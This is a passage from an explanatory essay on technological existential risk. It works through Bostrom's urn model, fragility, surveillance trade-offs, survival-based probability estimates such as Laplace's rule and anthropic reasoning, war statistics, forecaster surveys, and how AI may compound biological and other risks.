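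Protective inventions might instead make future technologies less dangerous. Better medicine, for example, reduces the danger of a pathogen that nobody has yet engineered. In terms of the urn, a ball's colour is not fixed until someone draws it. Nielsen first supposed that the laws of physics and the level of technology determined danger, but later came to think of it this way. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. Similarly, fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade.

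Finally, people might choose which technologies to draw, or at least change the order. Bostrom adapts his metaphor to allow this, imagining balls whose texture hints at their colour, and elastic bands that pull some balls out with others. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". He would discourage laser isotope separation, which could make bomb material cheaper to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

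Changing the order in which technologies arrive can reduce risk even if all of them are eventually developed. Suppose a new weapon carries a 2% annual risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives. If the defence comes ten years after the weapon, the total chance of catastrophe is 18%. If it comes five years after, the chance is 9.6%, and if it comes before the weapon, there is no period of exposure.

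Choosing draws well is difficult because many people draw at once. If fifty laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of pursuing a line of research that is best avoided, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pursue it. Choosing well therefore takes coordination, which the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

### What decides between doom and survival

Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe on the first draw, p₂ the chance on the second if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n draws is

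S = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When the risks are small, S is again close to e^(−H), where H is now the sum of the risks over draws rather than years. As before, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if that sum stays finite.

The following invented cases all start with a 1% risk on the first draw.

| How risk changes with each draw | Survival after 100 draws | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|
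| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0 |
| Rises by 3% of its previous value | 0.2% | 0 |
| Falls by 5% of its previous value | 82% | 82% |
| Protection cuts it by 5%, but inherent danger grows by 3% | 66% | 63% |
| Protection cuts it by 5%, but inherent danger grows by 6% | 23% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/n (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%, and so on) | 95% | 0 |

When each draw is 5% less risky than the last, the risks add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which gives the 82% chance of surviving forever. If inherent danger also grows by 3% a draw, each risk is 0.95 × 1.03, or 0.9785, times the one before, so the risks still shrink and add up to about 0.47. If inherent danger grows by more than about 5.3% a draw, the risk rises with every draw despite steady progress in protection. At 6%, for example, each risk is 1.007 times the one before.

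Whether humanity has a good chance of permanent survival or no chance therefore depends on a small difference in a rate that nobody can measure. This undermines both the claim that catastrophe is inevitable because technology keeps getting more dangerous and the claim that humanity is safe because protection keeps improving.

The 1/n case shows that a falling risk isn't always enough to make permanent survival possible. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival would stay above 82% for more than 200 million draws, and above one half for more than 10²⁹. Over the next few hundred inventions, this world is safer than the one with an 82% chance of surviving forever.

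The same first-draw risk can also reflect uncertainty about what the urn contains. Suppose there is an even chance that it contains no black balls and an even chance that 2% of draws are fatal. The risk on the first draw is again 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 draws is 57%, and it never falls below 50% however many draws are made. An observer could also learn something from the first draws about which urn it is, although how much survivors can learn from their own survival is a separate problem.

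All these figures depend on what counts as one draw. An analyst could count gene synthesis as one invention with one risk, or as twenty improvements that each carry a twentieth of that risk. The urn model also covers only the moment of invention. A grey ball such as the atomic bomb adds state risk every year after the draw, and a full calculation would include both that and the risk of new draws.

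### If protection changes the odds

If draws were strictly independent, earlier technologies could not affect the risk from later ones. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's proposed solution, which relies on policing and global governance to protect humanity from the next black ball. He counts institutional designs as technology, so by his definition the solution is itself a ball from the urn, and one that makes many others less dangerous. Critics who favour rapid progress have used this point to argue against him.

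Critics who say that technologies are not independent draws are right about the simple urn, but the exact statement of the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't assume independence. It requires only that humanity reach a dangerous set of capabilities while the world is still semi-anarchic, and that could happen even if many earlier inventions had made later ones safer.

A stronger version of this criticism is that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, so people should draw as quickly as they can. If an urn holds one black ball and one antidote, someone who draws a single ball has an even chance of getting the black one first, but someone who draws both together gets the antidote in time. With more people drawing, the antidote is more likely to come out before the black ball or alongside it.

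Discovering a defence doesn't put it into use. A vaccine may have to reach billions of people to counter a pathogen that might need only one release. A defence that only rich countries can afford may not stop an attack that almost anyone can afford. Faster research brings discoveries sooner but may not shorten the time needed to build factories or negotiate treaties by much. The premise that every danger has an antidote is also a guess. Bostrom allows that destruction could keep its advantage over defence even when technology is close to its practical limits.

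The critics have a better point when they argue that officials who can't tell which research will prove dangerous may also hold back research into defenses. A ban on laser isotope separation might stop companies that want cheaper reactor fuel but not governments that want bombs. This weakens the case for broad controls more than for narrow ones, because some dangers, such as new biological weapons, are fairly easy to recognize in advance.

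### Mapping the urn before drawing

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2025), the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn model makes invention look far more random than it is. Engineers develop technologies in steps, building on what they already understand. He proposes a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech tree" in strategy games, that would show which inventions lead to which and where the dangerous ones lie. People could then avoid developing the dangerous ones. Bostrom says that giving up technology in general looks unpromising. Ćirković replies that repairing a car in general also looks unpromising until you find a mechanic who knows what each part does.

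The comparison only partly helps Ćirković's case, because a mechanic learns from existing cars that have broken down many times, whereas the map would have to cover machines that nobody has built. He answers the objection that the task is too complex by listing things that were wrongly declared impossible, such as learning the chemical composition of distant stars, which Auguste Comte said nobody would ever do. He admits that these examples don't prove the problem solvable, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. That seems too generous to the proposal, since a government that relies on the map needs some reason to think it is accurate.

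Partial maps are more plausible. Long before anyone perfected cheaper enrichment, specialists could see that it would make bombs easier to build. Such a map would be least reliable for discoveries like the chain reaction, which depended on physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier.

Mapping also creates a danger, because a detailed guide to black balls would help anyone who wanted one. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing hazardous information. Nielsen suspects that with some weapons, knowing that a simple method exists may be almost enough to find it, and he adds that proving such a method possible is a very tempting puzzle for a scientist. The people doing the mapping would therefore need some of the secrecy that failed in the "easy nukes" story, though they would have to keep the map only from people who don't yet know where to look.

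### Fragility without a black ball

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that white and grey balls could be enough to bring civilization down. Each new technology may be useful and fairly safe, but it adds to the number of systems that other systems depend on. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

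His basic model is a system that fails if any one of its N components fails. If component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N).

With ten components that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 9.6% chance of failing. With twenty, it has an 18.2% chance. The risk rises only because there are more components.

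Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and draft animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern one that needs satellites, specialized chips and remote servers. Dependence can also be hidden. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers learned that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Companies pay to protect against their own losses, but not against the losses their failure would cause elsewhere, so he expects them to invest too little in resilience. Moderate investment could make the eventual collapse worse, because rarer failures give people more time to build complicated systems on top of a hidden weakness.

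The formula gives a strong result because it assumes that no component has a backup. If each of the ten components had a backup that also failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of losing both a component and its backup would be 0.01%, and the system's annual risk would fall from 9.6% to about 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on whether backups are independent. Two copies of the same software may fail for the same reason, and Manheim contrasts this with ecosystems, where different species can perform the same function.

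Manheim says his claim that fragility keeps growing would be wrong if new technologies in critical fields such as farming and transport favoured robustness, if resources became so abundant that resilience was easy to provide, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample, since engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Even if fragility grows, local failures would cause a collapse only if they spread or happened together and people could not return to simpler methods. Manheim thinks all this is plausible but says the risk is probably not yet critical.

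Danger can accumulate through fragility, which the urn model misses because no single draw needs to be fatal. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) approaches catastrophe through systemic risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a gradual build-up of AI-induced disruptions that weakens economic and political structures until it crosses a critical threshold.

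### A remedy for every later draw

Most safeguards address a particular technology. Bostrom argues that a combination of highly effective policing within countries and strong governance between them would protect against inventions that nobody can yet describe. If it worked, it would be the most general kind of carry-over, because governments could build it in response to one danger and use it against many later ones. How much it would help depends on the kind of vulnerability.

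| What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A safe nuclear first strike | Global governance |
| Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
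| A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental devastation | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Neither policing nor global governance would reliably prevent the accidental kind, because by definition even well-coordinated people would decide to go ahead. Manheim adds that policing would not reduce fragility, which doesn't depend on malicious actors, though global governance and limits on technology might. Policing and global governance would therefore affect many later draws, but not all.

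Even a very good remedy might only postpone catastrophe. Suppose it cuts the risk of each draw from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of surviving 100 draws rises from 37% to 90%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 is again only 37%. Multiplying every risk by the same fraction can't make an infinite sum of risks finite. To offer a chance of permanent survival, the institutions would have to keep improving, or lead to inventions that made later draws even safer. A long delay could still be worthwhile.

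Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that governments might have to build such a system before they know which technology it must guard against. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next, leaving only hours or days to respond. Global agreements take far longer, and the Cold War suggests that even an obvious danger may not speed them up. Both sides recognized the threat of nuclear war, yet after decades of effort they had agreed to only limited disarmament.

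Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to create powers like the Panopticon, but that this reason must be weighed against the reasons not to, some of which are very serious. A despot could use universal surveillance to prevent any rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if one faction or ideology captured it, there might be no rival society left to show that life could be better. A permanent loss of freedom of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe.

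The remedy would thus exchange some risk from new inventions for a lasting state risk of tyranny. Suppose the world makes one draw a year and the remedy cuts the risk of each from 1% to 0.1%, but adds a 0.2% annual chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both disasters for a century is then 74%, compared with 37% without the remedy. A tyranny risk above about 0.9% a year would make the remedy worse than doing nothing. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

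Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues that oppressive governments drive some of their victims to hate humanity, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's reasoning suggests the effect would have to be large to matter much. He thinks halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one such person or many thousands. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk only modestly. Bostrom's reasoning also weakens the case for Ćirković's proposal to reduce the danger through deradicalization, although Ćirković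 presents it mainly as a way to buy time.

Better design might reduce the danger of tyranny. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each official only the information a particular decision requires. Nielsen proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees that it protects liberty. He is struck that Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet has done relatively little harm with that knowledge. But Apple can't arrest anyone, and Bostrom's system would need that power in every country. Nielsen offers no design, and warns that people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime.

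## What survival so far can show

No technology has yet destroyed civilization. A long run of inventions without such a disaster is some evidence that technologies this dangerous are rare, but how strong that evidence is depends on how common people thought they were beforehand and on what counts as a separate invention.

### Laplace's rule

The usual starting point is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It assumes that each trial carries the same unknown chance of disaster, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the first trial. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. High values of p make such a run improbable, so they become less credible after it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives each value of p a weight of (n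 + 1)(1 − p)^n, where the factor n + 1 makes the weights add up to 1.

The chance that the next m trials are also safe is (1 − p)^m, averaged over these revised beliefs:

∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^n (1 − p)^m dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one disaster in those m trials is therefore

m/(n + m + 1).

After ten safe trials, for example, the chance of disaster is 1/12 (8.3%) on the next trial and 10/21 (48%) over the next ten.

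*A toy model for technological existential risk* (RobertHarling, 2020) applied this rule to the urn, where a black ball means human extinction. The result for the next century depends on what counts as a draw.

| What counts as a draw | Safe draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A year of the last 250 | 250 | 100 | 28.5% |
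| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 61.7% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90.5% |

The post gives the number of future person-years as 10 trillion in one place and 1 trillion in another. The smaller number fits a population of about ten billion over a hundred years. Using the larger one would raise the answer to 94%.

RobertHarling noticed that the size of the unit hardly affects the result but did not show why. When n and m are large, the 1 in the formula is negligible, and the answer is m/(n + m), the share of all draws, past and future, that are still to come. That share is the same whether output is counted in millions or billions of dollars, but it changes a great deal when the draws are units of output instead of years, because the economy grows. The 90.5% mostly reflects a growth forecast. If output grows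 by 2% a year, the next century will account for about nine tenths of everything produced from 1750 to the end of that century.

A commenter on the post objected that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, because it never allows for an urn with no black balls. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn has no black balls, and Laplace's assumption holds otherwise. After 250 safe draws, the chance of a black ball in the next 100 is then 0.1% instead of 28.5%, though neither figure deserves much trust. The gap is so large because Laplace's assumption implies a 90% chance that more than a tenth of the balls are black. A long safe run from such an urn is very unlikely, so nearly all the probability shifts to the urn with no black balls.

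### The years since Nagasaki

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as a safe trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% chance of use in the next year and a 55% chance in the next hundred. These figures cover any use in war, including a single bomb on a battlefield, so the chance of a global catastrophe is lower. But the count starts just after the only two nuclear attacks in history, which biases the estimates downward. Including 1945 as a year of use raises them to 2.4% and 80%.

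Other starting beliefs give very different answers from the same 81 years.

| Belief before the 81 years | Chance of use next year | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Values near 0 and 100% are more likely (the "Jeffreys prior", a standard alternative) | 0.6% | 33% |
| The yearly chance is either 1% or 0.1%, with even odds | 0.4% | 27% |
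| Laplace's assumption, plus 1,000 imaginary safe years | 0.09% | 8.5% |
| An even chance that use is impossible, otherwise Laplace | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The last row makes no sense for a weapon that a country has already used. The other rows are hard to rule out, and their estimates of the risk over the next century range from 8.5% to 55%. Eighty-one years is too short to show which of them is right. In the third row, the safe record lowers the probability that the yearly hazard is 1% only from 50% to 32%. In the fourth, it lowers the risk over the next century from 9.1% to 8.5%.

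Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, compares treating 62 years without nuclear war as proof of safety to a friend who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and then says it is perfectly safe. The friend's survival is evidence, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking the hobby dangerous. Dynomight concludes that the 62 years should modestly lower an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. In most of science, the starting belief matters little because data soon outweigh it. It matters far more for existential risk because there is so little evidence, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.

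Some formulas estimate risk only from the length of the record without a failure, so they can't distinguish a dangerous technology from a harmless one of the same age. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses one that sets the chance of failure at 1/(3n) after n periods without a failure. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper, that comes to about 0.43% a year. The microwave oven is about as old as the atomic bomb, so the formula would give it the same chance of causing a global catastrophe.

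Analysts can bring in more evidence by splitting a catastrophe into steps. The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. The steps may be easier to judge than the whole, but people can still disagree enormously about them. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

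### Why the estimate falls even if nobody learns

After n years without an event, Laplace's estimate of the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For nuclear use, the estimate was 8.3% after ten years and 2.4% after forty, and it is now 1.2%. The calculation assumes that the true hazard never changed, so the estimate fell only because each safe year made higher values of that hazard less plausible. The decline is therefore not evidence that governments have become better at avoiding nuclear use.

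A record without catastrophes can't show whether the hazard was rising or falling, because the chance of surviving a period depends only on the cumulative hazard, H. For example, the hazard of nuclear war could have stayed at 0.4% a year for all 81 years, fallen steadily from 0.8% to zero, or risen steadily from zero to 0.8%. H is 0.324 in each case, so the chance of avoiding war throughout was 72% in all three. If the hazard then stays at its final level, the chance of war in the next century is 33% if the hazard had been steady, zero if it had fallen and 55% if it had risen.

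To tell whether people have learned, analysts need events, such as nuclear near misses, that are common enough to compare early years with late ones. They also need some assurance that people recorded those events equally well in both periods.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Nobody would be alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so every observer finds a past without one, however high the risk was. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* raises this objection to the idea that planet-destroying events must be rare because life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that leaves no observers.

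A simpler model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates how large the error could be. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption had an even chance of happening in some past period, and that humanity's ancestors had a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, the eruption strikes 500. People survive on 50 of those and on the 500 that escaped, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, and the error would have no limit.

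But with a 90% chance of survival, the factor is only 1.06. The objection is therefore weak for most of the catastrophes people fear from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. A war that killed 15% of humanity would leave almost seven billion people to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary, though weak, evidence. When a commenter raised selection effects, RobertHarling similarly replied that Bostrom's black balls need not cause extinction.

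The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, rejects the objection even for extinction. These critics accept that survivors' records contain too few catastrophes on average. But survival is also more likely where the danger is low, so someone who raises an estimate to allow for the missing catastrophes should lower it again to allow for having survived, and the two corrections cancel.

A hypothetical set of 2,000 inhabited worlds shows why survival counts as evidence. Half have a 1% yearly risk of extinction and half have a 0.1% risk. After 81 years, about 443 of the dangerous worlds and 922 of the safer ones still have people. Only 32% of the surviving worlds are therefore dangerous, which matches the ordinary calculation. A survivor who treated survival as uninformative would overestimate the chance of living on a dangerous world, putting it at 50%.

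The objection is stronger if the unknown hazard is the same on every world, as it might be if it came from a law of physics. Some worlds would then have survivors whether the hazard was 1% or 0.1%, so people who saw themselves as a random pick from everyone alive at this stage of history would learn nothing about the hazard from being alive. But it is unclear why they should compare themselves with that group, and a different group can give a different answer.

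The "doomsday argument" also depends on such a choice. It holds that people alive today are unlikely to be among the very first humans, so a large share of all the humans who will ever live have probably already been born. Beard and colleagues found that writers had used versions of it to support estimates ranging from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will do so within a century.

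### The natural extinction rate

The record is far longer for natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ). They conclude that the true rate is probably below one in 87,000, which would make that chance 10%, and almost certainly below one in 14,000, which would make it about one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival to one in 870,000 a year, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

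This method needs no starting belief about the hazard, but it gives only an upper limit. Applied to 81 years without nuclear use, it rules out only yearly risks above 2.8%. A yearly risk of 2.8% would still make nuclear use within a century 94% likely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether observer selection could have biased their results. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop science, so that only species with long histories could ask the question. In their basic model, where the decisive step towards science could come at any time by chance, this selection effect weakens the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were high, the few species to reach science would mostly have done so early, and so would have a short history rather than a long one like ours.

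The limits fail only if early science was virtually impossible. In the extreme case, science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, and we can learn nothing about the risk from a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other evidence is consistent with the limits. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

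These limits don't apply to new technologies, because they cover only risks that stayed constant or fell over human history. Surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence of how people behave with them. President Kennedy put the chance of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure gives an extinction risk of one in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk.

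Baum thinks the long record is weak evidence even about natural hazards, because people now depend on a global civilization that has existed for only a tiny part of that time. A solar storm that stone-age hunters would have noticed only as lights in the sky could disable power grids today. Baum's objection applies mainly to the collapse of civilization. If a natural hazard now threatened extinction at a rate well above the old limits, modern conditions would have to account for most of the danger. For example, a natural disease with a one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction would have to be 14 to 870 times as dangerous as it was for earlier humans, depending on which limit is right.

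### The long peace

Wars are frequent and leave survivors, so they should offer a better test of whether a danger has fallen. In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "long peace". If the long peace reflects a real change, people may have learned something from two world wars that also protects them from nuclear war.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and battle deaths ranged from 1,000 to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

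| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The drop after 1940 could be due to chance, because war sizes follow a pattern that produces long quiet spells. Above about 7,000 deaths, they fit a power law, which means that very large wars are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Each time the size threshold doubles, the share of wars at least that large falls by only about 31%. If American heights had the same average as now but followed a power law, Clauset writes, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass many short ones before meeting a giant, and in the same way many smaller wars can occur between very large ones.

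Clauset tested for a real change by simulating histories in which nothing changed. He kept the year each war began but picked its size at random from the sizes of the real wars. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. The post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically convincing. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would become convincing only a few decades sooner. If nothing has changed, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

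Efforts to prevent war may still have helped, since with so few large wars the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. Clauset rules out only a dramatic change. He also suggests that peace among the European powers may have offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The data end in 2003, so they leave out the war in Ukraine.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined for centuries. He and Clauset disagree partly about how to measure it. Pinker divides deaths by population. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to the number of people, so that doubling Canada's population, for example, would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He argues that because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it would make almost any steady series of wars look like a decline.

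Deaths per head better measure a person's chance of dying in a war, while total deaths better show whether states have become less prone to fight large ones. Global catastrophe is often defined by the share of humanity killed, and by that standard another war with 16.6 million battle deaths would kill about 0.2% of people alive today, far below Bostrom's 15%. Statisticians also disagree about whether war is declining. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites work by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb that finds no evidence of a decline in very large wars, and other work that finds a downward trend.

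### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can use evidence that these formulas leave out, such as the state of biotechnology or relations between governments. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, regards the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best source available. Its 170 participants, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, debated the questions in groups and could revise their answers several times. These are their median final forecasts of the probability that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

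| Pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts' medians for engineered pathogens imply a yearly hazard of about 0.15% until 2030, 0.36% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. The hazard implied by the superforecasters' medians also rises after 2030, from 0.03% to 0.06%, but then hardly falls. These conversions are rough because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median for another.

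The tournament's median forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 4% among superforecasters and 8% among experts, or about 0.05% and 0.1% a year. Both annual rates are far below the 1.2% a year that Laplace's rule gives for nuclear use, as they should be for a much worse event.

The experts' forecasts for 2100 are a little over twice as high as the superforecasters' for natural pandemics and about two and a half times as high for engineered ones. Clancy estimates that the experts' figure for the yearly risk of human extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. Even after reading each other's arguments, the two groups disagreed most about extinction, the only one of these events with no record.

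## How the dangers of different technologies affect one another

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave separate probabilities for nuclear war and engineered pathogens. To combine such figures into a total, an analyst has to know how the dangers are related. The question with the urn model was whether one invention changes the odds that a later one will be dangerous, but existing dangers may also affect each other. Even if earlier inventions did not change the odds that AI would be dangerous, AI could still make nuclear weapons more dangerous.

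### Combining three risks

Suppose that three technologies each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe this century. The total depends on how the dangers are related.

| Relation between the dangers | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 30% | 0 |
| Independent | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| A shared cause makes all three more likely | 24.5% | 4.9% |
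| They always strike together | 10% | 10% |

If three dangers are independent and each has a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In the shared-cause case, a war between great powers has a 20% chance of happening. Each danger has a 30% chance of striking if the war happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is still 10%.

The expected number of catastrophes is 0.3 in every row. When dangers tend to strike together, at least one catastrophe is less likely, but several are more likely. The chance of at least one matters most if any single catastrophe would cause extinction, while the chance of several matters most if people could survive one but not two.

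A shared cause lowers the total in the table only because the table holds each danger at 10%. In practice, a shared cause usually makes each danger larger. Without any chance of war, each danger in the example would be 5% and the total would be 14.3%, so the possibility of war adds about 10 percentage points to the total.

Because the chances of surviving independent dangers multiply, the value of reducing one danger depends on how large the others are. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance of survival from 1.6% to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% looks like a bigger improvement, but the overall chance rises only to 3.2%. When they asked people to divide a fixed budget among several such risks, participants spread the money too evenly, giving too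 little to the deadliest.

This matters much less when the risks are small. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, slightly raising the 90% chance is worth only 10% more than raising the 99% chance by the same amount. Elga notes that Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. For someone who thinks each risk is well below 10%, adding the risks gives a good approximation of the total risk.

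### Risk factors

Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe by itself. He measures a factor by how much the total would fall without it. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Ord puts the total at one in six, so that would be a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. This is far more than the risk from asteroids, although asteroid research may seem more directly connected to human survival than diplomacy.

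The contributions of different risk factors don't have to add up to the total risk. For example, if a catastrophe required both a great-power crisis and a warning system failure at the same time, preventing either would remove the whole risk, so each factor would account for 100% of it.

Ord's rough guess is that climate change has about a one in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century, but may add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor, by making other catastrophes more likely. Much of this would come from the strain on governments, which would have less money and goodwill left for other problems. Ord also worries that people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, since better education and many other good things probably lower existential risk a little.

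### When one technology makes another easier to misuse

A technology can also increase the danger from another one directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) examines how AI might do this to biological, cyber and nuclear dangers. It uses a formula common in national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

The formula estimates risk by multiplying threat (who might do harm and what they are able to do), vulnerability (the weaknesses they could exploit) and consequence (the resulting damage). AI could raise all three, and if it raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by 73%. The report treats the formula as a rule of thumb because the three quantities affect one another. For example, attackers adapt to new defences.

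The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

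Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibilities of AI having no effect and of AI making success less likely. People with AI tended to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

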